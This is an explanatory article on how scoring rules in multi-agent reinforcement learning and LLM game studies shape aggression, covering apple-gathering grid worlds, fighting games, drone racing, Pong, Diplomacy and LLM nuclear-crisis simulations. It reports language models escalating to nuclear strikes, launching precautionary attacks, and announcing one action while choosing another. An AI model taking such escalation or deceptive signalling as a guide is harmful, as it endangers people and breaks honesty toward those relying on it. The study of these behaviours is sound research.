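# How game scoring rules shape the aggression that AI agents learn

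## What a scoring rule is and how aggression is measured

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Researchers study it mostly through games, from small grid worlds where players gather apples to the board game Diplomacy. More recently, they have also had language models play out military crises. Players attack each other constantly in some of these games and hardly ever in others. One obvious possible cause is the scoring rule, meaning everything that turns the course of a game into a player's reward. Experiments can test how far the rule determines the behaviour, but interpreting them requires some game theory and attention to what they count as an attack.

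### Agents, rewards and Markov games

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe the basic loop. An agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent then adjusts its policy, which is the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes. The loop runs until the episode, one play of the game, is over. What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted return,

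$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward matters. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now.

That is the value Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used by default for their grid-world agents. Each agent kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrected it from experience:

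$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If an action turns out better than the agent expected, the agent raises its estimate for that action and picks it more often. The agents chose every action at random at the start of training and one in ten at random by the end. Nothing in the procedure refers specifically to attacking, so an agent learns to make an attack only if it comes to expect a higher return from it than from the alternatives.

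The formal model for several learners is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the next state from all players' actions, and a reward function for each player. Player $i$'s payoff is the expected discounted sum of its own rewards, which depends on every player's policy. A habit that raised the player's payoff early in training may therefore stop doing so as the others learn. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agent.

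Many newer experiments skip this training. Researchers give a written description of the game to a large language model, already trained on a vast body of text, and ask it for a move. The model gets the scoring rule from the prompt, and any tendencies from its earlier training carry over into the game.

### Four payoff tables

A payoff table is the smallest possible game: one state, one simultaneous move each. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

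In a zero-sum game one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Rock-Paper-Scissors is the standard case, and every cell adds up to zero:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Games whose cells add up to some other constant work the same way. In a general-sum game the total varies, so the players can gain together or lose together. The cells of Chicken add up to 6, 5, 5 and 0:

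| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

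A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. The Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, shows one that is also stable:

| Stag Hunt | Hunt | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Desert | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both hunting and both deserting are equilibria here. Moving from the second to the first lifts each player from 1 to 4, and once there neither wants to leave. In a constant-sum game, as Maisonhaute and colleagues point out, no Pareto improvement exists anywhere. Two players in such a game have no truce to find that both would prefer to fighting on. (With three or more players, two of them can still gain together at a third's expense.)

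Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are all social dilemmas. The usual test has four letters: $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ the punishment for mutual defection, $T$ the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and $S$ the sucker's payoff for that cooperator. Leibo and colleagues require:

- $R > P$
- $R > S$
- $2R > T + S$, so that cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other
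- either $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear)

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed (4 > 3) and fear (1 > 0). Chicken has only greed, since a player facing a defector does better to give way. The Stag Hunt has only fear, because nobody gains by deserting a loyal partner, but a hunter who expects the partner to desert does better to desert too. A designer who wants to reduce aggression can therefore remove the temptation to attack and still leave the fear of being attacked.

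No single action in a grid world counts as defection, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies. They measure how aggressive a policy is, label it cooperative below one threshold and defecting above another, and leave the policies in between unlabelled. They then play cooperators and defectors against one another in every pairing and average the returns to get $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. If these four numbers meet the conditions for a social dilemma, the grid world counts as one. The result therefore depends partly on the thresholds the experimenters choose.

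### The parts of a scoring rule

A scoring rule sets what the game counts, whose results enter a player's score, how results become a win or a share, and when counting stops. Three games show how much these can differ. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) presents a commons game in which agents eat apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. In Diplomacy, seven powers compete over a map of Europe with 34 scoring provinces, called supply centres, and a power wins by holding 18 of them. *Richelieu* (2024), which presents a Diplomacy-playing agent, uses a points system from human tournaments. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has three language models lead rival nuclear powers through a crisis.

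| | Commons game | Diplomacy, tournament points | Payne's crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Apples eaten | Supply centres held | Territory, which shifts towards the side that escalated further that turn |
| Whose results enter | The player's own | The player's own and its rank | Both sides', as one balance |
| Win or share | No winner | 93 points for a sole win and 1 for each loser; in a draw 37, 14 and 7 for the top three | A lead of 5 is a knockout; otherwise the side ahead at the end wins |
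| When counting stops | End of the episode, 1,000 steps | Sole win or draw | Knockout, surrender, mutual all-out nuclear war or the turn limit |

As the top row shows, the games differ in how they reward aggression. In the commons game, hitting another player earns nothing directly. In Diplomacy, a power starts with three or four centres and twelve begin unowned, so nobody can reach 18 without taking at least two from rivals. In Payne's game, a side gains ground by out-escalating its opponent, so some of the escalation he reports is simply competent play.

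Researchers also compute scores that are not part of the players' reward. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models by a score that adds the year a power survives to, its number of supply centres, and a bonus for winning early. In games that end in 1925, a survivor with ten centres gets 1,935. One more year alive counts as much as one more centre. That weighting is debatable, but the models were not trained on it. Such a score becomes a scoring rule only if the players are trained on it or told to pursue it.

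### How studies count aggression

For comparing games, aggression means behaviour that removes, damages or takes from another player, as measured by a stated count. The choice of count can greatly affect how aggressive an agent appears.

In the grid worlds, agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes its target from the game. Leibo and colleagues measure aggression by dividing the number of times an agent fires by the time during which both players are active. They leave out the rest of the time because an agent that has just removed its rival has nobody to shoot at, which would make successful attackers seem less aggressive. The rate measures shots rather than damage. Removing a player takes two hits in their game, so an agent with poor aim that fires constantly scores as more aggressive than an accurate one that needs only two shots. Shots fired in self-defence also count the same as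 shots that start a fight.

Perolat and colleagues instead measure the effect of hits with a "peace" metric, the average number of players who are not sitting out a penalty. A player who is hit sits out for 25 steps, so with twelve players and 1,000 steps, forty hits lower peace from 12 to 11. Missed shots don't affect the metric.

Neither number measures harm to the group. Perolat's agents first learned to harvest so fast that they depleted the apples. They then learned to tag each other, and peace declined steadily. But the total harvest and its sustainability rose over the same period, because having more players in time-out gave the apples a chance to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. With the beam enabled, however, inequality rose on maps where players could shut others out of a region.

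For Diplomacy, *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning in language models, counts the supply centres and regions a player controls at the end of the game. These totals omit failed attacks and include centres taken when nobody owned them, which hurts no one. Duffy and colleagues also look at the orders players give. When their prompts told a small model, Mistral-Small, in increasingly strong terms to attack, the share of its units ordered to hold fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, with no retraining or change to the game's rules. The hold rate is a rough measure of restraint, though, because a unit may move into an empty province. The software also eventually enters a hold when a model fails to produce a legal order, so some apparent restraint may be error. Duffy and colleagues measure hostile language in the negotiations separately, which seems right, since a player can send polite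 messages while attacking.

A cruder measure is the share of games that end in war. In Chupilkin's (2026) *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, language models chose each period between attacking and doing nothing, and a single attack ended the game. War broke out in 52 of 80 baseline games, or 65%. This share doesn't distinguish the 25 wars in which one side struck a passive opponent from the 27 in which both struck at once. It also doesn't reflect the attackers' stated reasons, some of which were precautionary. For example, GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was to avoid the worst payoff.

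The share of games with a war also can't show whether individual players become more aggressive when the number of players changes, because each added player is another who could start a war. The share rose to 81.3% with a third player. Chupilkin's counts of attackers allow a fairer comparison. In the two-player games, 79 of 160 players attacked (49%), compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-player games, so individual players did become more aggressive.

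Crisis simulations score actions by severity. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave each of eight simulated nations an escalation score. A partial replication, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), lists weights from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The designers chose these weights by judgement. In a plain sum, thirty peace offers cancel one nuclear strike, and one strike by one nation raises the eight-nation average by 7.5 points. GPT-3.5's average rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario with no initial conflict, but the average alone doesn't show whether widespread posturing or a few terrible acts caused the rise. Rivera and colleagues' breakdown of actions by severity is more informative.

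Payne uses a ladder of thirty options, with values from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war. The models see only the verbal descriptions. A higher rung does not always mean more damage. "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", which means several tactical strikes, stands at 725, while "Strategic Nuclear Threat", a threat against cities, stands at 850. If aggression requires damage, only the first counts. The simulation also includes random accidents that push an action above the level the model chose. Both times GPT-5.2 reached 1000, it had chosen a lower option, 950 in one game and 725 in the other. The ladder does not measure legality either, so a strike on a barracks and a strike on a hospital could share a rung. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds separate measures of legal and moral risk to simulations of this kind.

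### Competitiveness, retaliation, deception and spite

Players can compete fiercely without aggression. Maisonhaute and colleagues cite an experiment with the video game Pong in which agents trained with zero-sum rewards learned to bounce the ball off the walls at sharp angles and finished rallies sooner. The paddles cannot touch each other, so no move counts as an attack.

Retaliation is aggression in response to aggression. Measuring it requires a record of the order of events, because a simple count of attacks does not show which ones were responses. It also requires opponents who attack, since a policy that never fires among peaceful agents might still fire if attacked. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a test in which eight agents share a territory with one aggressive outsider, which was trained among agents that received extra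 rewards for destruction. Groups that still know how to defend themselves do much better than groups that divide the land just as fairly but have forgotten how.

Deception is measured separately from aggression. Payne's models announce an action and then choose one, and he treats the gap between the two as a sign of how far a player's word can be trusted. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat (350) but carried out a conventional operation (80), which was misleading but also milder than what it had announced. On the next turn it announced 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1000, so the recorded gap was 275 even though the model had not bluffed.

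Spite is a desire to frustrate what others want for its own sake, rather than to gain something by harming them. Counting an agent's attacks cannot show spite because the count doesn't include the motive for each attack.

### Three hard cases

An agent can block a rival by standing in a narrow corridor, which Leibo and colleagues mention as a form of defection that takes some coordination. Blocking falls outside the definition of aggression because the blocker takes nothing the rival already has, and it would not be included in a count of beam shots. Yet a rival stuck for 25 steps may lose as many apples as one in time-out for 25 steps. The definition depends on the means rather than the size of the loss, so an experimenter who cares about blocking has to count it separately. Guarding a patch of apples by shooting intruders, which one of Perolat's agents learned to do when it alone had the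 beam, is aggression on any reading.

Punishing a cheat counts as aggression, even if the cheat deserved it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied foraging agents that learn to punish others for eating forbidden berries. When the forbidden berry is poisonous, the agents benefit because the poison acts late and the punishment helps them connect the berry with the harm. Exempting this kind of punishment would require deciding who broke which norm, so it seems better to count it and report what provoked it.

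Price-cutting is the most awkward of the three cases. A seller who undercuts a competitor and wins its existing customers has taken something the competitor held, much as a Diplomacy player takes a supply centre, so the definition covers it. Winning a customer who had bought from nobody is no more aggressive than reaching an apple first. Buyers gain from the lower price, but neither seller's score includes that gain. Measuring aggression by counting customers taken would therefore make a healthy market look very aggressive.

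## When attacking a rival pays, with or without points for it

In a fighting game, a designer can pay an agent directly for hurting its opponent. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, built a test platform from five such games, among them Street Fighter II, in which each fighter tries to run down the other's hit points. The obvious reward is +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing it. A reward like this, which arrives rarely, is called sparse. Their agents learned poorly from it, so Li and colleagues added a dense reward, one that arrives throughout the fight. Adding extra reward to guide learning is known as reward shaping. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

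$$r = \alpha\,[\,\lambda \times \text{damage dealt} - \text{damage taken} + \text{bonus}\,]$$

The bonus comes at the end of the game and is negative for the loser. The factor $\alpha$ scales the whole sum, and $\lambda$ controls how aggressive the agent becomes. Suppose that in an exchange of blows the opponent loses 10 hit points and the agent loses 20. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent's reward before scaling is −10, so it has a reason to avoid such exchanges. With $\lambda = 3$, the reward is +10, which makes the exchange worthwhile even though the agent loses more hit points than its opponent.

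Raising $\lambda$ above 1 also lets both fighters gain from trading blows. The rewards for damage add up to zero when $\lambda = 1$, but when $\lambda = 3$, two fighters who each lose 10 hit points both earn 20. The winner's bonus discourages such exchanges, since it grows with the hit points the winner has left. The default is 3 in three of the games and 1 in the other two, values chosen for performance rather than style.

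Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did set out to produce different styles. They trained three agents for duels in the online game Blade & Soul, which last at most three minutes. Every agent got 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss, and a running reward for changes in the hit-point margin. The other weights varied:

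| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own hit points against opponent's | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a duel | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The defensive agent's duels nearly always ran to the time limit. The aggressive and balanced agents received the same reward for damage, so the gap between them must come from the penalties for time and distance, neither of which depends on damage. A time step lasts a tenth of a second, so over a full duel the aggressive agent's time penalty adds up to 14.4 points before discounting, more than the reward for a win. A designer can therefore make an agent more aggressive without increasing its reward for damage. Oh and colleagues changed both penalties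 at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Duel length is also a rough measure of aggression. *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compares fighting agents trained with default and defensive rewards. The defensive agent kept further away but used projectiles slightly more often, so counting shots would rank it as more aggressive.

The aggressive agent's strong record against professionals is limited evidence for attacking, because it covers only twelve duels. Oh and colleagues attribute the record partly to the agent never giving its human opponents the breaks people need between bouts of fighting. In 1,000 duels against a baseline agent trained without any style rewards, the aggressive agent won 59.5%, slightly less than the balanced agent (63.8%) and the defensive one (63.2%).

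### Paying only for results

Agents rewarded for damage can be expected to do damage, so it is more informative to reward them for results and see what they do to each other. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) did this with small racing drones. Its dense reward gave a drone credit at every step for getting closer to the next gate. Its sparse reward gave 10 points for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small deductions for abrupt turning and for crashing. The paper describes the sparse reward as a reward for winning, although a drone that never leads still earns points for every gate it passes.

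They trained policies on a sparse reward and a dense reward, both alone and against a rival, and added a reward for overtaking to the dense one when there was a rival. They then ran fifty simulated races between each pair of the four policies on each track. The policy trained on the sparse reward against a rival won 91.17% of its races on average. The dense policies failed on tracks with obstacles, where a drone loses reward because it has to move away from the next gate before it can reach it. Training against a rival also mattered, since the sparse policy trained alone managed one of the two obstacle tracks but never completed a run on the harder one.

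Neither reward has a term for hindering a rival, but the drones sometimes did it anyway. In one race with real drones, the leader flew wide into a gate and forced its follower into the frame. This damaged the follower, so it counts as aggression and not just as blocking. Such a move can benefit the leader because a drone that leads for a whole lap of the six-gate track earns 110 points before deductions, while one that trails throughout earns 30. The drone that crashes takes the penalty, even if its rival caused the crash. Once its rival had crashed, the same policy slowed from an average of 5.9 metres per second to 5.3, since no other drone could now take its points.

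The evidence for deliberate obstruction is thin, though. Pasumarti and colleagues show one blocking manoeuvre but don't report how often the policy blocked. Their policy crashed in all three of its real races against the dense policy trained with a rival, twice while clearly ahead. They attribute the crashes to the opponent's unfamiliar behaviour, so collisions in these races are a poor measure of aggression.

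Simulated wrestlers and runners provide clearer cases. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) started their agents on a dense reward for basic skills such as standing and walking, and faded it to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training. After that, agents received only +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. In one game, two agents start face to face and race to reach a goal on the far side. Four-legged agents learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs, neither of which earned points in itself. Humanoid agents under the same rule mostly avoided each other and ran, perhaps because a two-legged body risks falling over in a collision.

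In a sumo game where an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, a dense reward, given at every step, made agents less aggressive. Agents that kept it throughout training, alongside the reward for winning, learned only to stand and move towards the centre. A humanoid got 5 points for every step it stayed upright, so standing for 200 steps earned as much as a win. Agents whose dense reward was phased out during training learned to charge and to knock opponents over with their heads, and they won most of their matches against the first group. Whether a dense reward encourages aggression therefore depends on which behaviour it rewards.

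Rewarding only wins can also lead to too much attacking, at least for a while. In Generals.io, a grid strategy game, a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) reports that self-play with only a reward for winning quickly settled on massing an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With an added shaping reward for improving the ratio of its land, army and castles to the opponent's, the agent took fewer risks and won 71.9% of games against the unshaped version. This kind of shaping rewards changes in a position's value, so an advantage that a player gains and then loses earns nothing overall. In principle, it doesn't change the best policy, only which policy the agent finds.

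Later work supports the reading that the 2025 agent attacked crudely because of how it was trained, not because the win condition made crude attacking inevitable. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) gave their agent only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They began training with the two bases close together, so that even a clumsy agent would sometimes capture one, and gradually moved them apart. Their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They don't measure how often it attacks, but a strategy that good defenders could reliably fend off would not have produced those scores.

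### Gathering: no points for a hit

Somebody wins in all of these games. The study of learned aggression in games without a winner began with Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two players move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. A collected apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player from the game for a fixed number of steps. Neither player gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself.

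Leibo and colleagues varied the two delays and trained agents for 40 million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps. The agents fired more often when apples were slow to reappear and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

The second result arises because the removal time, which Leibo and colleagues call the cost of conflict, hurts the target and benefits the shooter. As an invented example, suppose a patch yields one apple every five steps, so two peaceful players collect 100 each in 1,000 steps. An attacker spends 10 steps aiming and collecting nothing, then collects 5 apples in 25 steps alone. Repeating this 35-step cycle earns it about 143 apples, more than the 100 from peaceful play. If a hit removed the rival for only 5 steps, the attacker would earn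 about 67 and do better by not attacking. It breaks even at a removal time of 10 steps.

### From apples to a payoff matrix

To find out what kind of dilemma Gathering is, Leibo and colleagues played cooperative policies against defecting ones and recorded the average returns in an empirical payoff matrix for each combination of the two delays. The cooperative policies came from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defecting policies came from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. "Cooperating" in these matrices therefore means playing like an agent trained with plentiful apples, even when the game being tested has few.

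Most of the games that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The invented numbers show why. An attacker facing a peaceful player earns 143. The victim collects its usual one apple every ten steps, but only while the attacker is aiming, so it earns about 29. If both attack and each wins half the duels, they take turns having the patch to themselves and earn about 71 each.

| Invented example | Peaceful | Attack |
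|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 100, 100 | 29, 143 |
| Attack | 143, 29 | 71, 71 |

Both greed and fear give players a reason to defect. Greed is the 43 extra apples a player gets by attacking a peaceful opponent. Fear is the difference between the 71 apples a player gets by shooting back at an attacker and the 29 it gets by staying peaceful, because a player who never shoots back never gets any time alone. Leibo and colleagues explain the fear they measured in the real game the same way.

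### Wolfpack and the size of the network

Leibo and colleagues' second game, Wolfpack, also produces Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Two wolves chase a prey. When either one touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture or the set distance was larger. Some pairs met up before hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Defection here means hunting alone, which isn't aggression because it takes nothing from the other wolf.

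Larger neural networks, which allow more complex behaviour, led agents to defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that a larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, the harder behaviour is attacking, because hitting a moving rival requires paying attention to the other player and collecting apples hardly does. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

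Aggression is hard to predict from payoffs alone, because more capable agents can be more hostile in one game and more cooperative in another with the same kind of payoff table. Experience also affected aggression. Agents in Gathering that learned from a larger store of past play became less aggressive, apparently because extra practice helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

### Tagging in a commons

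Experimenters set how scarce apples are in Gathering, but in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, often called Harvest, scarcity depends on how the agents behave. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and 0% with none. A group that picks too many apples can therefore wipe out its supply until the next episode.

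For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and the twelve agents learned not to use the tagging beam because it brought them nothing. They then began to over-harvest. At the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From around episode 1,500, they learned that tagging a rival saved scarce apples for themselves, and over time they began tagging when apples were less and less scarce. Attacking had become worthwhile because the agents' skill had created a shortage, even though the reward hadn't changed.

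Perolat and colleagues also compared policies that tag with policies that don't, for every possible split of the group between the two. Late in training, a player did better by tagging whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the average return was highest when seven players did not tag. Some tagging helped the group by leaving fewer players eating, but individual incentives led players to tag more than was useful to the group.

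In Gathering, by contrast, apples return on a timer however few are left, so taking a player out of the game protects nothing. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses Gathering to test policies written by language models, notes that aggression in the game wastes time and lowers total welfare. In the invented example above, two attackers collect 142 apples in total, while two peaceful players collect 200. The same beam, which earns zero points in both games, can therefore help or harm the group depending on how the resource regrows.

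Agents also benefited from holding territory. When only one agent had the beam, it guarded a patch and collected more than the others, which exhausted the rest of the map. When every agent had the beam and walls left each region with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

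Later work has confirmed this pattern but found limits to it. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes Harvest's eventual sustainability to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the original results with the same kind of learning algorithm, deep Q-learning. When they used PPO, a newer and more widely used algorithm, with the same reward, their agents never recovered from the over-harvesting phase, regardless of training time or settings. The reward alone therefore doesn't guarantee a recovery.

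### When removal pays and when it doesn't

The case for expecting unrewarded aggression can be set out in four premises:

1. A rival who is out of play stops collecting.
2. The attacker can collect at least some of what the rival leaves behind.
3. That gain is larger than what the attacker gives up by chasing and aiming.
4. The learner can discover the connection, even though the extra apples arrive some time after the shot.

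If all four premises hold, an agent that maximises its own score will tend to learn to attack. The rules of both apple games guarantee the first, but any of the others can be false.

The fourth fails for learners that are too limited or that never come across the benefit. Smaller networks attacked less in Gathering, as did agents that cared less about later reward. The third fails when removal is too short, and a designer can also make it fail by charging for shots. In Cleanup, a related game that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also uses, firing the penalty beam costs the shooter one point. At that price the invented attacker, who needs two hits per removal, would earn at most 86 points instead of 143, and peace would pay better. (Crediting the shooter with part of its rival's score would weaken the premise too, because the rival's lost apples would then count against the shot.)

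Making apples abundant tests the second premise. Leibo and colleagues found that when apples reappeared fast enough, even their most far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack. A single agent couldn't keep up with the supply, so it gained nothing extra from a rival's absence. In the example, suppose apples are so common that each player can pick up one every five steps whether or not the other is there. Peaceful players then score 200 each, while the attacker still scores 143. The finding is good evidence for the argument because the agents, beam and scoring stayed the same, but the aggression disappeared when removing a rival no longer brought more apples.

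The commons game complicates this, since tagging there spread to situations where apples were still fairly plentiful. The likely explanation is that regrowth depends on how many apples remain, so each apple a rival eats also lowers the chance of new ones later. Plentiful apples are therefore a surplus only if the supply would meet the players' demand for the rest of the episode.

Having twelve players also weakens the second premise, because the apples saved by tagging one rival may go to any of the other ten players rather than to the tagger. A player guarding a region with one entrance can keep the apples inside for itself, which may be why walls made such a difference to who got the apples.

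When resources are scarce, greater capability can worsen collective outcomes even if agents have no way to attack. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied AI agents that repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource of limited capacity. Whether more sophisticated agents improved or worsened outcomes depended on the ratio of capacity to population. When the resource was scarce, agents that learned by reinforcement overloaded it more.

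The argument is weaker for language models that haven't been trained on the game's score, since they may not respond to abundant resources as a score-maximiser would. In the simulated foraging world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had abundant energy and could reproduce no further, while GPT-4o agents in the same position kept exploring. Exploring is harmless, but it shows that such an agent won't necessarily stop when it has enough.

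## Scoring players relative to their rivals

In the apple games, shooting a rival pays only when the shooter ends up with more apples. A scoring rule that subtracts the rival's result drops that condition, because whatever the rival loses then counts as a gain. The simplest two-player version is

$$u_i = r_i - \lambda r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is player $i$'s own result, $r_j$ is the rival's, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the rival's result counts against $i$. Each player maximises its own total when $\lambda = 0$ and its margin over the other when $\lambda = 1$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the game zero-sum even if it wasn't before.

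### A Stag Hunt between rivals

In the Stag Hunt, subtracting $\lambda$ times the other player's payoff gives these scores, with the original payoffs in the first column:

| Player's score | λ = 0 | λ = 1/4 | λ = 1/2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Player deserts a hunter | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both desert | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Player hunts, partner deserts | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |

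Mutual hunting is an equilibrium only while $4 - 4\lambda \geq 3$, or $\lambda \leq 1/4$. Above 1/4, deserting is better whatever the partner does, because it was already the better reply to a deserter. The original game had fear but no greed. Relative scoring adds greed, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. At $\lambda = 1$ the dilemma disappears, because hunting together and deserting together both score 0, although hunting together still brings in four times as much food.

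Smaller weights also discourage hunting. A player unsure whether its partner will hunt should hunt only if the chance that the partner does is at least $(1+2\lambda)/(2-2\lambda)$. This threshold rises from 50% at $\lambda = 0$ to 67% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

Chicken happens to have the same threshold. Giving way to a defector scores $1 - 4\lambda$ and crashing scores 0, so when $\lambda$ is above 1/4 a player scores higher by crashing, even though a crash is the worst material outcome for both. Relative scoring matters only in games where the players can gain something together. In a constant-sum game, the two results always add up to $c$, so $u_i = (1+\lambda)r_i - \lambda c$, which ranks the outcomes exactly as $r_i$ does.

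The same arithmetic applies to shooting, which is aggressive, unlike deserting a hunter. In the previous section's invented apple patch, the attacker broke even at a removal time of 10 steps. With a relative score, the break-even point is $10/(1+\lambda)$ steps, so at $\lambda = 1$ it falls to 5.

Relative scoring also makes abundance less effective at preventing aggression. In the version of the patch with plentiful apples, an attacker loses 57 apples by attacking but its rival loses 143, so attacking is worthwhile for any $\lambda$ above 0.4.

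### Nine versions of Pong

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) varied the scoring of Pong from fully competitive to fully cooperative. Two agents each controlled a paddle and learned from the screen image. An agent that missed the ball always got −1, and the agent that scored got a reward $\rho$. The researchers lowered $\rho$ from 1 to −1 in steps of 0.25 and trained a pair of agents at each value. If a player's own result is −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, $\rho$ is exactly the $\lambda$ in the formula above. When $\rho$ is negative, a player shares its opponent's loss.

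| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

Fully competitive agents hit angled shots and served quickly. Fully cooperative agents sometimes held both paddles at the top edge and passed the ball straight across, which could keep it in play indefinitely.

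Between the two extremes, play changed unevenly. As the reward for scoring fell, rallies first got shorter, then jumped from an average of 6 hits to over 400 between −0.5 and −0.75. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.25 to make play slightly friendlier would have led to shorter rallies and more angled shots. The averages come from ten games per trained pair, so it is unclear how much a second training run would have differed. The long rallies also varied widely from game to game, with standard deviations above 500 hits.

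Shared penalties also discouraged agents from serving. The agent that has just scored must press a button to restart play. With $\rho$ at 0 or below, agents could only lose points by playing, so they learned not to press it, and play resumed only when one of their occasional random moves happened to be the right one. The competitive agents served eagerly, perhaps partly because they overestimated their future reward. They expected around 0.5 in most positions, when two equally good players of a zero-sum game should expect about 0.

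### Selection in small populations

Players can end up competing on relative score even if nobody designs the game that way. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a rare newcomer playing differently cannot displace it. The standard definition assumes an infinite population. Schaffer (1988) extended it to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. The extension matters because a newcomer to a small group can do well by lowering the others' scores.

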